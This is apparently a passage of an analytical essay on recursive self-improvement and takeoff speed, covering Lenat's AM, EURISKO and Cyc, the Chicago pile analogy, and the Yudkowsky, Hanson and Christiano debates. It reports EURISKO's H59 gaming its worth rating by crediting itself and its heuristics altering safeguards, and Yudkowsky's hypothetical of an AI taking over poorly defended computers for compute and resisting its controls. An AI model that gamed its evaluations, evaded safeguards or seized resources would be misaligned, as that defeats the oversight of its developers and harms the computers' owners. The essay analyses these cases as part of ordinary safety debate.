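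Even a steady 10% gain in intelligence per generation doesn't determine how long the process takes. If each generation takes two years to design the next, 49 generations take 98 years. If each machine also thinks twice as fast as the one before, the design times are two years, one year, six months and so on, so all 49 take less than four years. Chalmers treats this "speed explosion" as separate from an intelligence explosion, which it may or may not accompany, and he accepts that physical limits would cut it short.

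### Thorstad's objection and a reply

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given good grounds for the growth premise. Chalmers's direct support for it is brief. He thinks a 10% gain would probably produce breakthroughs worth more than 10%, and gives the example of Turing, whose relatively small advantage in design ability let him design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

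Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had yet to be made, so it cannot show that returns will be sustained over many rounds. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. It is also not obvious that Turing's computers could design anything. I think the example fails for these reasons.

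Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas tend to get harder to find in most fields. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. For example, if nine-tenths of a program's running time can be cut to nothing and the rest cannot be cut at all, the program becomes only ten times faster. Progress in hardware may bring much smaller gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Fast growth has misled forecasters before. World population had been growing faster than exponentially, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026.

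The best reply starts from a restriction Chalmers had already made, that the premise only has to hold for one kind of machine, and for enough steps. A sceptic therefore has to show that the gains shrink early, not just that they shrink eventually. Thorstad answers that even a slight decline becomes large over many rounds, but how large depends very sharply on the rate. Suppose the first gain is 10% and each later gain is a fixed fraction of the one before. The series levels off at about 7 times its starting level if that fraction is 95%, and at about 17,000 times if it is 99%. Both series have diminishing returns, but only the first falls short of superintelligence on any ordinary understanding of the word.

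Progress can also speed up while ideas get harder to find, because better machines can do more research. Suppose that each improvement takes twice as much work as the last. If each generation of machines works three times as fast as the one before, each improvement takes two-thirds as long as the last, but if each generation is only one and a half times as fast, each improvement takes a third longer. Thorstad grants that several models of an intelligence explosion already include this kind of falling productivity.

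The reply shows that an explosion is compatible with diminishing returns, but it doesn't supply the evidence Thorstad asks for. He is right that Good and Chalmers never established the growth premise. But he goes too far in writing that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", since his reasons for expecting a slowdown don't show when it would come. Whether machines that design better than people would set off an explosion depends on how fast research effort grows compared with the difficulty of the next improvement, and Good's definition and Chalmers's induction include no figures for these.

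## AM, EURISKO and Cyc: programs meant to reach a self-sustaining level

Good and Chalmers argued about hypothetical machines, whereas the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built programs and reported whether they kept finding improvements or ran out of them. AM (1976) made discoveries in mathematics. EURISKO (about 1981 to 1983) also worked on its own methods of discovery. Cyc, which Lenat started in 1984, is a store of common-sense knowledge that he expected would eventually grow mainly by reading.

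### AM and its small Lisp programs

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford. According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), an earlier program of Lenat's had perfectly performed the one task he designed it for but could do nothing else, so he gave AM no target. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them.

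Each concept in AM had a definition, a short program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. Lenat wrote these in Lisp, a language whose programs are lists that other programs can easily take apart and rearrange. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, gives the example of a "set of sets", whose definition checks that an object is a set and that every member is a set. To generalise the concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places, which gives a working definition of a list of lists. AM treated the new program as defining a concept worth having, and later looked for examples of it and patterns among them.

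AM used its heuristics to choose which changes to try. One heuristic was to loosen any test that objects rarely pass. Two sets are rarely equal, so AM loosened the test for equality, and one result was a test of whether two sets have the same number of members. That led towards the idea of number. AM went on from union to addition and multiplication, and then to the reverse of multiplication, which gives divisors. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, which led AM to the numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

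After about 200 discoveries, AM began to propose more poor concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, according to Johnson. Lenat added some heuristics by hand, which raised the share slightly.

Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics and that each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so the number of discoveries should roughly equal the number of heuristics. AM could add new concepts but not new heuristics, so its discoveries did not replace the heuristics they used up.

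### EURISKO and heuristics that rewrite heuristics

The obvious remedy was to treat heuristics as one more subject to explore. EURISKO represents every concept and every heuristic as a "unit", a record with labelled slots. A heuristic that generalises mathematical concepts can therefore also generalise heuristics, including itself.

Lenat describes how EURISKO generalised a heuristic called H12. H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record. Before running, H12 applied a quick test to see whether it might be relevant, and then a fuller one. The quick test consisted of several conditions joined by "and". EURISKO replaced the "and" with "or", so meeting any one condition was enough. The new version passed the quick test much more often but passed the full test no more often than before, so the change achieved nothing.

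EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics, each of which would have prevented the change. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic, and another was never to generalise a heuristic's quick test. Since most of these rules were probably too sweeping, EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second. This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, because a failed change to one heuristic made the program slightly better at changing others.

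Some of EURISKO's changes to itself were self-defeating. During what Lenat calls a daring but ill-advised experiment, it produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. That heuristic was also machine-made, and EURISKO happened to delete it among the first, which stopped the deletions. If EURISKO had deleted it last, the program would have lost every heuristic it had made.

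Another heuristic, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of a possible 1,000. Lenat was excited until he saw that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. He found this kind of behaviour hard to prevent because the heuristics could alter any safeguard he wrote, so he finally put a small part of the code where they could not modify it. Minsky had said that a self-improving program must be able to recognise an improvement, and H59 shows that a program can lose this ability by modifying itself.

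EURISKO's work in mathematics gives a rough idea of how productive the loop was. Lenat supplied 50 heuristics for the subject. The program ran for about 500 hours, considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Of those, 11 were valuable new heuristics, or 0.22 for each original one. If every later heuristic had been equally productive, the chain would have ended at about 64 heuristics, including the original 50. This figure is only an illustration, since a longer run might have found more. But Lenat reports that none of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked.

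EURISKO could also edit parts of its own code. Most of these edits were useless or introduced bugs, though a few were improvements. Its changes to the code that controlled its main loop always introduced bugs.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in *Traveller*, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled hundreds of pages, and each ship had about 50 features to decide on. Lenat, who had never played, entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, supplied a reasonable starting fleet of 20 large ships, and had EURISKO change the design and simulate battles. After each battle, it searched for rules that would explain why the winning fleet had won.

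EURISKO won the 1981 national tournament with a fleet of 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most entrants brought about 20 ships with huge guns. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 50 ships and destroyed the entire enemy fleet. Its fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit, an idea from a simulated battle in which one side's only survivor was a lifeboat.

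Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to real navies.

The 1982 tournament is better evidence of learning that builds on itself. The organisers changed the rules and, Lenat told Johnson, released the final version only about a week before the event. In 1981 that would not have been long enough to develop a fleet. By 1982, EURISKO had general heuristics that still held under the new rules, such as one recommending designs that are almost extreme. It won again. The organisers said they would end the tournaments if it won a third time, and Lenat did not enter it again.

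Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the 1981 win and EURISKO with about 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. The program ran for about 1,300 hours. Every 12 hours or so, he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He wrote that EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs, but that some of its mistakes would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time" if he had not caught them. There is no record of how EURISKO would have done without him, so the wins don't show that its improvements could sustain themselves.

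### Why small edits stopped working

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), trace AM's success to a close match between Lisp and mathematics. Many mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small change to one of them has a good chance of producing another. This is like changing one digit of a telephone number, which often gives somebody else's number, rather than one letter in a paragraph, which usually gives a misprint.

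In Lenat's first attempts, each heuristic was written in Lisp as one block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, and some blocks ran to more than a page. Changing them almost always produced something useless or worse. AM had run into the same problem in mathematics. As it built on its own discoveries, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its changes to them stopped making sense. Its early success therefore made later success harder, which is the opposite of what a chain reaction requires.

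To solve this, Lenat divided each heuristic among dozens of small slots. For example, many heuristics ended by printing a message, so he created a slot for final messages. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to yield good heuristics again. But each new subject needed new slots. EURISKO could propose some of these itself, about one new kind for every seven heuristics.

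In effect, the diagnosis was that the programs lacked generality. They did well only where the notation let nearly blind edits produce meaningful results, and Lenat had done most of the work of finding such a notation. Like any other subject, the study of how to discover things needed a suitable notation, and Lisp didn't fit it. To keep improving, EURISKO would have had to invent suitable notation as fast as its discoveries outgrew the old one. Lenat called this a major focus of his work in 1983 but did not report that it had succeeded.

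Most of this evidence comes from Lenat himself, who never released the code of either program. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. Ken Haase rebuilt EURISKO at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s as a program called Cyrano. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong post, overlooks this work when it says that nobody seemed to have seriously tried to confirm EURISKO's results. Cyrano started with sets and arrived at numbers, as AM had, and *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) also stresses that a program's notation has to match its meaning. This supports the diagnosis, though it doesn't confirm EURISKO's other results. Lenat's original code has since turned up in the backups of Stanford's AI laboratory, so researchers may now be able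 to check more of them.

### Cyc and the predicted crossover

Three years after the paper with Brown, Lenat gave a different explanation. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) say that AM and EURISKO stalled because they started with too little knowledge. They compare the programs to a campfire that dies out because it is too small, and too far from the nearest trees, to start a major blaze. They add that Lenat had hoped the limit would turn out to be the need to learn new representations. He could have compared the two explanations by giving EURISKO much more knowledge and seeing whether it ran longer, but he reported no such experiment.

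The paper describes three ways for a program to gain knowledge:

- **People enter it by hand.** This is slow, but the rate stays roughly constant.
- **The program reads.** This hardly works at first, because writers leave out what everyone knows. Told that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened, a reader realises that Wellington outlived Napoleon. A program has to know that the dead do not grieve. The more it knows, the faster it can learn from text, until reading overtakes entry by hand.
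- **The program makes discoveries.** This also gets faster as knowledge grows, and it is the only way to go beyond what people already know.

The crossover from hand entry to reading is a capability threshold rather than a gain threshold, because a program that reads will eventually run out of things that people have written. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that no one would find out whether a program's rate of discovery would rise or fall until it had passed that point. They expected a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge after about two decades, one of hand entry and one of reading, and they left open whether its progress would then run away.

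They gave an unusually definite estimate of the size needed, under a million frames, where each frame records one concept, like a unit in EURISKO. One of their calculations multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each to get 900,000. Another, from Minsky, multiplied four lasting memories an hour by the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to age 21 to get 800,000. They believed a program might need only 20 to 50% of this shared knowledge.

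In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) wrote that Cyc had about half a million entries and that he expected it to have 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he expected it to become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly on its own and from online texts. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the title's question was "September 1, 1994." Each new fact was taking less work to enter than the last, which was encouraging, but people were still entering the facts.

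Cyc did not reach the predicted crossover, when reading would take over from writing axioms by hand. Lenat (1995) reports about a million hand-written axioms and gives no sign that reading had taken over. Liu (2025) writes in *Cyc* that the project eventually reached 30 million rules. The table compares these results with the predictions.

| | Predicted in 1987 and 1989 | Outcome, mostly from Liu |
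|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Under a million frames | 30 million rules |
| Labour | About 200 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | About $50 million | About $200 million |
| Learning mostly by itself | By about the end of 1994 | Not by 2025 |

Rules and frames are different units, but a rough conversion is possible. EURISKO's frame for an energy gun has about 20 slots. If each slot counts as one rule, Cyc's 30 million rules make about 1.5 million frames, more than Lenat and Feigenbaum thought necessary. So Cyc probably reached the size they had specified, but it still had to rely on people.

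Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, which involved adding new information to Cyc and building a new way for doctors to query it. This is ordinary software work and doesn't suggest that Cyc learned medicine by reading. Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that there is no evidence of its general intelligence, partly because the company behind it was so secretive. That secrecy makes the lack of evidence less informative, but a program that could teach itself from text would have been very valuable, so the company had a strong incentive to demonstrate one.

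In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram (2023), who also spent decades building large stores of computable knowledge, judges Lenat more kindly and agrees wholeheartedly that a useful AI needs a lot of knowledge of the world. The success of language models supports this view. But they acquire their knowledge from text, without starting from a large stock of hand-entered facts, so Lenat was wrong that people would have to type in the first million pieces.

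### The 2008 exchange over Cyc

The economist Robin Hanson defended Lenat's bet in December 2008, during a debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. Yudkowsky had called EURISKO perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, but he considered Cyc a mistake. In a blog post, *I Heart CYC*, Hanson replied that anyone who admired EURISKO so much should take seriously the lesson its creator drew from it. Lenat had concluded that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that their architecture matters less than researchers think. Hanson found this reasonable, and added that if architecture is overrated, a new architecture is less likely to set off a sudden takeoff.

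Yudkowsky denied that Cyc contained much knowledge. He proposed replacing all its English labels with meaningless ones and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well after such a change, because its moves don't depend on the pieces' names. He thought the test would show that Cyc contained knowledge about a few simple mathematical objects and almost none about the real world. He also objected that Cyc lacked many other parts of a mind, such as reasoning with probabilities.

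Yudkowsky was right about Cyc's prospects, but his test doesn't show that a machine can't get knowledge from symbols. A language model starts with words as arbitrary numbers and learns a great deal from how they occur together in text. Hanson's general point about content has held up better than his example, since language models have gained much of their ability from training on more text. But they also needed an architecture that could learn from it.

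### The bootstrap fallacy

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) reports that one view has a fairly strong following in AI and cognitive science: it is a fallacy, known as the "bootstrap fallacy", to expect a machine to improve itself without limit. This view is based on decades of learning programs that stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. AM and EURISKO are the usual examples, which Hall finds ironic because they came closest to the kind of learning that people wanted.

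There is also a theoretical argument for the saying. Any program that learns has to favour some possibilities over others. The more strongly it does so, the faster it can learn, but the fewer subjects it can learn about. AM fits this well, because Lisp steered it towards ideas that take a line or two to write down, which helped with elementary mathematics and hurt with heuristics. The argument doesn't show where this trade-off between speed and generality becomes too severe for self-improvement to continue.

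Hall replies that the case for the fallacy mostly generalises from brains and systems below the level of universality, the ability to improve without limit. He argues that the scientific community as a whole is above this level. His reply is logically sound, since if a threshold exists, every program below it will stall. But the same record of stalled programs would be expected if there were no threshold and all such programs stalled.

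The reply therefore protects the threshold claim but makes it hard to test. If "below the threshold" just means "ran out of steam", no failure could count against the claim. Lenat's version was easier to test because he named a quantity, a size and a date, and Cyc's history counts heavily against it. Someone could still say that the real threshold is 100 million rules, or that it depends on something other than the number of rules, but each such change makes the claim less informative unless it comes with a new prediction.

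A critical-mass argument can be tested on systems below the threshold, because a chain's total rises more and more steeply as the multiplication factor *k* approaches 1. If adding knowledge or heuristics brings a program closer to the threshold, the length of its runs should grow faster than the amount people put in. One test would be to give the same program 100, 200 and 400 heuristics and count its useful discoveries before it stalls. A count that only doubles each time would show no sign of a chain, but much faster growth could mean that a threshold lies ahead, even if the program stalls every time.

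Lenat never reported a series of experiments like this. His estimate that AM made about one discovery per heuristic suggests that discoveries grew in proportion to the number of heuristics. When he added heuristics by hand, AM made some further discoveries and then stopped again, which suggests the same thing.

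## Yudkowsky's seed AI and the replies to it

AM and EURISKO had stalled long before Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about self-improving AI, but he did not see this as a reason to abandon the idea. He set out the case for a seed AI in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007) places the idea within a theory of the layers that make up a mind, from program code to deliberate thought.

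His colleagues Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), explain why this looked sensible. In 2003 no approach to AI worked very well, so it was reasonable to guess that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and that anyone who understood it could write a small, clean program that would do the rest. A commenter on their post adds that this was a plan as well as a forecast, because the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, intended to build a seed AI itself.

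Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, then succeeded without that understanding. Soares and Bensinger concede that people at MIRI were slow to see how far it might go. Deep learning also made seed AI less likely to come first, because a program can more easily redesign a small system that people understand than a huge one that nobody understands.

### A loop that feeds on itself

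Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in his debate with Hanson in late 2008. MIRI (2013) collected the debate as a book. In *Hard Takeoff*, he points out that natural selection improved brains without getting much better at selecting, and that human brains then built up knowledge without getting much better as brains. An AI that rewrites its own way of thinking would be different, because it would improve the thing that makes the improvements.

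He compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total paid out grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the interest rate and *t* is time. If the owner buys more bonds with it, growth depends on how much there already is:

d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives *y* = e^(*mt*) for a starting value of 1.

At 5% a year, a £100 bond pays £500 over a century to an owner who spends the interest. With continuous reinvestment, it grows to about £14,800.

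Yudkowsky concluded that an AI's self-improvement should either peter out quickly or run away. It would proceed gradually only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, and kept doing so through every change of hardware and method. He called this a "keyhole" and thought an AI was unlikely to pass through it.

The bond equation doesn't support this conclusion. Growth at 3% a year doubles the total in 23 years, and at 3% an hour in 23 hours. Both processes are self-reinforcing, and no particular value of *m* separates slow growth from explosive growth. To conclude "fizzle or explode", one also needs a reason to expect very low or very high rates.

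In the comments under the post, Yudkowsky argued that possible rates of self-improvement cover an enormous range, and only a narrow band of it would look gradual to people. Landing in that band would be a coincidence, much as a planet with liveable temperatures is rare in a universe that is mostly far too hot or far too cold. One commenter replied that an AI's speed is not set by chance in this way, because people do all the early work on the AI, perhaps for many years, and it then relies on the human economy for its parts. This is a strong reply, since a loop that starts at the pace of human research has to pass through the middle of the range as it speeds up, though it might not stay there long.

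In 2013 Yudkowsky replaced the two outcomes with three, which he described as points along a spectrum. He sorted them by the multiplication factor, *k*.

| Outcome | Reason to expect it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle (*k* below 1) | Each equal gain in performance takes many times more computing than the last | AI is rarely worth its cost, and life goes on much as before |
| Combustion (*k* slightly above 1) | The world economy already reinvests its gains and grows exponentially | Growth speeds up until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year |
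| Explosion (*k* well above 1) | An AI can reinvest in its own software and hardware, which people cannot do with their brains | One system pulls far ahead within a short time |

Self-improvement would fizzle if, for example, each improvement equaled the natural logarithm of the work put in. A million units of work would then yield about 13.8155. If the AI added this to its million units and tried again, the result would still be 13.8155 to four decimal places, so reinvestment would gain it practically nothing.

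Yudkowsky attributed the middle outcome roughly to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. He still favoured the explosion, but he presented the size of the returns as an open problem that needed a formal theory. This is better than his 2008 position, because a gentle course now requires only returns similar to those the economy has had for decades, rather than a coincidence.

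### The point at which an AI can do AI theory

Yudkowsky did not expect the runaway to start with a program's first successful edit to its own code, which EURISKO had already managed. An AI's code is based on theory that people work out. A program that can edit code but can't add to the theory will run out of changes that the theory suggests, and then has to wait for people to extend it.

This is why he set the test of rewriting a textbook on AI. A system that passed it could take over the whole chain, from ideas about intelligence down to lines of code. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he called this "a watershed moment". He guessed that it would come at about the time the system's design could handle whatever people can handle, though he did not trust the intuition behind this guess. So in 2008 his main threshold was near human-level capability and required considerable generality.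 He allowed that a chain of improvements might begin below this threshold and carry the AI up to it, which is closer to his later view that a narrow programming AI might be enough.

In his account, theory is special because of insight, meaning knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His main example is Newton's calculus. He also mentions the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, which can make far more kinds of protein than the cell needed when the ribosome evolved. But insights do not repeat, so nobody can invent calculus a second time to make it twice as powerful. If progress in AI theory depends on such insights, it is likely to come in bursts with waits between them, and the average *k* will be hard to measure.

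*Hard Takeoff* also describes a threshold that depends on hardware rather than on the AI becoming more capable. Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that is improving so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a great many, and has 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, the changes will take five years instead of fifty. Each later improvement also runs on far more hardware, so it helps more and is more likely to lead to others. The AI could pass the gain threshold in this way without any new idea, just as a pile of uranium can reach critical mass when somebody adds more uranium.

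This could happen to an AI on a small cluster. It is much less likely for one that already runs in the largest data centres, because there is no hardware supply 10,000 times larger for it to take. Yudkowsky also restricted the argument to programs that were already improving, and wrote that he wouldn't fear Cyc on a computer the size of the Moon.

### The Chicago pile

Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of a threshold is the first self-sustaining artificial nuclear chain reaction. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. Fermi had calculated that *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, would reach the threshold of 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. Rods coated with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the finished pile below that threshold.

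On 2 December the team withdrew the last rod in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out by another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he stopped the reaction 28 minutes later, after fourteen doublings had multiplied the count by about 16,000.

The pile's *k* was 1.0006. If it had been 0.9994, just over a tenth of a per cent lower, the reaction would have died away. Over 10,000 rounds, a chain grows to about 400 times its starting size when *k* is 1.0006 and shrinks to about a four-hundredth of it when *k* is 0.9994.

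Yudkowsky adds that about 0.6% of the neutrons from a fission come late, from the decay of its products. Without these delayed neutrons, the pile's *k* would have been only 0.9946, so the chain reaction depended on them to grow. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast as it did. Two reactors with the same *k* can therefore grow at very different speeds if their generation times differ. Waiting for new chips or for a long training run would slow an AI takeoff in a similar way.

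A few uranium atoms split spontaneously, so new neutrons were always entering the chain. Earlier in the day, the neutron count had settled at levels that rose more and more steeply as *k* approached 1, so someone tracking them could see the threshold coming. Fermi could also use theory to work out where it was. Yudkowsky argues that nobody has such a theory for AI, and that a person who just kept adding bricks to the pile to see what happened would have been in great danger.

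Yudkowsky acknowledged two ways in which an AI would differ from the nuclear pile. An AI can't repeatedly apply the same improvement to the same line of code, so its growth would be uneven and its *k* would be only a rough average. Also, unlike uranium, which doesn't push control rods back out, an AI might look for a way around whatever was holding it back.

The illustration concerns a single pile that goes from nearly inert to very active, not the jump in explosive power from TNT to the atomic bomb. Grace distinguishes the two and adds that older explosives also depended on chain reactions. She also considers whether a series of weaker nuclear weapons would have come first if no critical mass had been needed. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, so such weapons would have had less than seven years to appear. Even a steady climb over those years would have equaled about a thousand years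 of progress at the earlier rate, so the jump would have been abrupt with or without a critical mass.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky looked to evolution for evidence about minds. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, though the human brain is three or four times as large and is wired somewhat differently. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago, which left little time for evolution to produce many complicated new organs. Yet only humans have worked out how to reach the Moon. So a fairly small change in a brain's design can make an enormous difference to what it can do, and Yudkowsky suggested that there may be a threshold of generality somewhere between the two species.

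In 2008 he said this was only a light suggestion. The gap might instead have opened through a cascade, in which better models of other individuals led to language, language to politics, and politics to stronger selection for cleverness. Or early humans might have become more curious without becoming much more able.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a more serious difficulty in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which Scott Alexander quotes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at these things, but did not evolve because they would have done little to help a chimpanzee reproduce. AI companies, by contrast, are looking for useful abilities and will make any easy improvement as soon as they find it. Alexander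 compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but that jump is little evidence of how sales grow at companies that had a sales department from the start.

Yudkowsky replied that evolution was not selecting humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain was general enough for nuclear engineering too. He took this to show that some small design changes can make a mind capable in many subjects at once. He granted that the path to generality should be at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it.

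That concession greatly weakens the argument. The human case is good evidence that a general intelligence is possible and doesn't need a separate mechanism for every science, but it is weak evidence that engineers who want generality will get none of it for years and then all of it at once. Alexander took the possibility of a fast takeoff seriously, but ended up thinking that the comparison deserves little weight. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's answer, yet its author's view shifted only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

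The comparison also concerns the wrong threshold for a critical-mass argument. People reached the Moon by accumulating knowledge while their brains stayed much the same, as Yudkowsky himself stressed. If humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees did not, it was a capability threshold for language or science. This leaves open whether each improvement an AI made to itself would lead to more than one further improvement.

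Yudkowsky drew another, more useful conclusion from the same history. If each step up in intelligence took ten times as much effort as the last, evolution should have needed far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified", but it is some evidence against a fizzle at or below human level. It is weaker evidence about what happens above that level, which evolution has not reached.

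### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed another threshold in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his account, the speed at which a system gets more intelligent is the effort that goes into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. At first the effort comes from the system's developers and the rest of the world. The "crossover" is the point after which most of it comes from the system itself. From then on, every gain in the system's ability adds to the main source of effort, so Bostrom expected growth to speed up unless improvement became harder just as quickly.

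A system can reach the crossover with *k* well below 1, so the crossover is different from the gain threshold. Suppose again that people add improvements of their own in every round, this time 10. Output then levels off at 10/(1 − *k*) improvements a round. People supply 10 of these, so the system's share is *k*.

| *k* | Improvements per round, once output settles | Share due to earlier improvements |
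|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 14 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90% |

On these assumptions, the crossover comes when *k* passes 0.5. At 0.9, the system does nine-tenths of the work of improving itself, but its progress would still die out if people stopped contributing. A high share of the work is therefore a sign that a system is nearing the gain threshold, but not proof that it has crossed it.

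### Hanson on innovations that spread

Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about where the loop of self-improvement would be. He expected it to run through the work of many people and projects, as it did when farming and industry spread. Britain industrialised through inventions by different people, as gears helped them to build steam engines and steam engines made railways possible. An AI project would likewise get most of its tools and ideas from others, and others would soon use whatever it discovered. Hanson also thought that human power comes mainly from accumulated culture, which a single clever machine could not easily outdo.

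This argument allows for rapid change. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson predicted the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double, compared with roughly 25 years today. But the gain threshold, if there is one, would then apply to the economy as a whole. No single program would have to cross it, and one laboratory would not suddenly leave all the others behind.

Yudkowsky answered that minds can't be added together in the way this requires. Four chimpanzees together have as much brain as one human, but they can't do a human's work. A thousand scientists who read a field's papers and talk to one another are not equivalent to one scientist who has read everything and can connect it directly. People have to solve large problems in groups because they can't build a larger person, but an AI might not have that limitation.

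He later pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It became better than any human without using any of the tactics people had developed over centuries. In about two years, one laboratory had taken Go programs from never having beaten a professional to far beyond human ability. This is evidence against the view that accumulated human knowledge protects against sudden gains. Christiano replies that few people had been trying hard at Go, which left large gains for one group to make, and he expects fewer such jumps in an industry with trillions of dollars of investment. Go also has fixed rules and a definite winner, so the program could practise without any outside information, whereas an AI usually has to run an experiment to find out whether a new training method works.

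Hanson's forecast that the first human-level machines would be copies of scanned human brains has also fared badly, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. But his claim about shared innovation doesn't depend on that forecast. In Burtsev's model, several laboratories are each below the threshold while the group as a whole is above it, which is the kind of case Hanson had in mind.

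### Christiano on slightly worse self-improvers

Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate after Hanson. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This would still be a drastic change, because output would grow by about 19% a year during those four years. He told Alexander that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

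His reply to the self-improvement argument is that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. An AI that helps research a little will be followed by one that speeds it up noticeably, and then by one that speeds it up greatly. Each will add to the pace of research before the next arrives. He also considered the idea that some systems stop improving while others can improve without limit. If the ability to improve without limit is very useful, he argued, developers will give up speed or accept higher costs to get it early, so the first systems to have it will be weak.

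Yudkowsky replied that an almost critical pile had indeed existed in Chicago, "one hour earlier". We cannot infer from the existence of a slightly worse version how long the interval before the better one will be. The results of a mediocre self-improver also need not look like a milder version of what comes next, if its *k* is 0.999 and its successor's is 1.001. He thought the interval for AI might be about a month, or perhaps an hour.

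Yudkowsky is right that a smooth change in design does not guarantee a smooth change in results. But the hour in Chicago came from how Fermi ran the experiment, with the pile already complete and only a rod left to pull out. How long AI spends close to the threshold depends on who is raising *k* and how fast. Until *k* passes 1, progress depends on human researchers, with growing help from their machines, finding new methods and training new models. This takes months or years unless something like a sudden supply of hardware shortens it. Yudkowsky's estimate of a month comes from comparing the last 10,000 years of human history with the much longer history of evolution, so it has the same weakness as the comparison with chimpanzees.

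Alexander sided mostly with Christiano. AI was already making research slightly easier in 2021, when OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes code. For Yudkowsky to be right, better AI would have to hardly help at all for a long time after that, before a sudden leap. Alexander thought this was possible but needed specific evidence, which he did not see.

The two men struggled to settle the matter with predictions. Yudkowsky also expects steady growth until shortly before the end, so until then their views imply the same observations. They eventually bet on when an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The bet tests how quickly AI gets better at mathematics but has little bearing on whether self-improvement has a critical point.

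### Whether *k* above 1 is the right threshold

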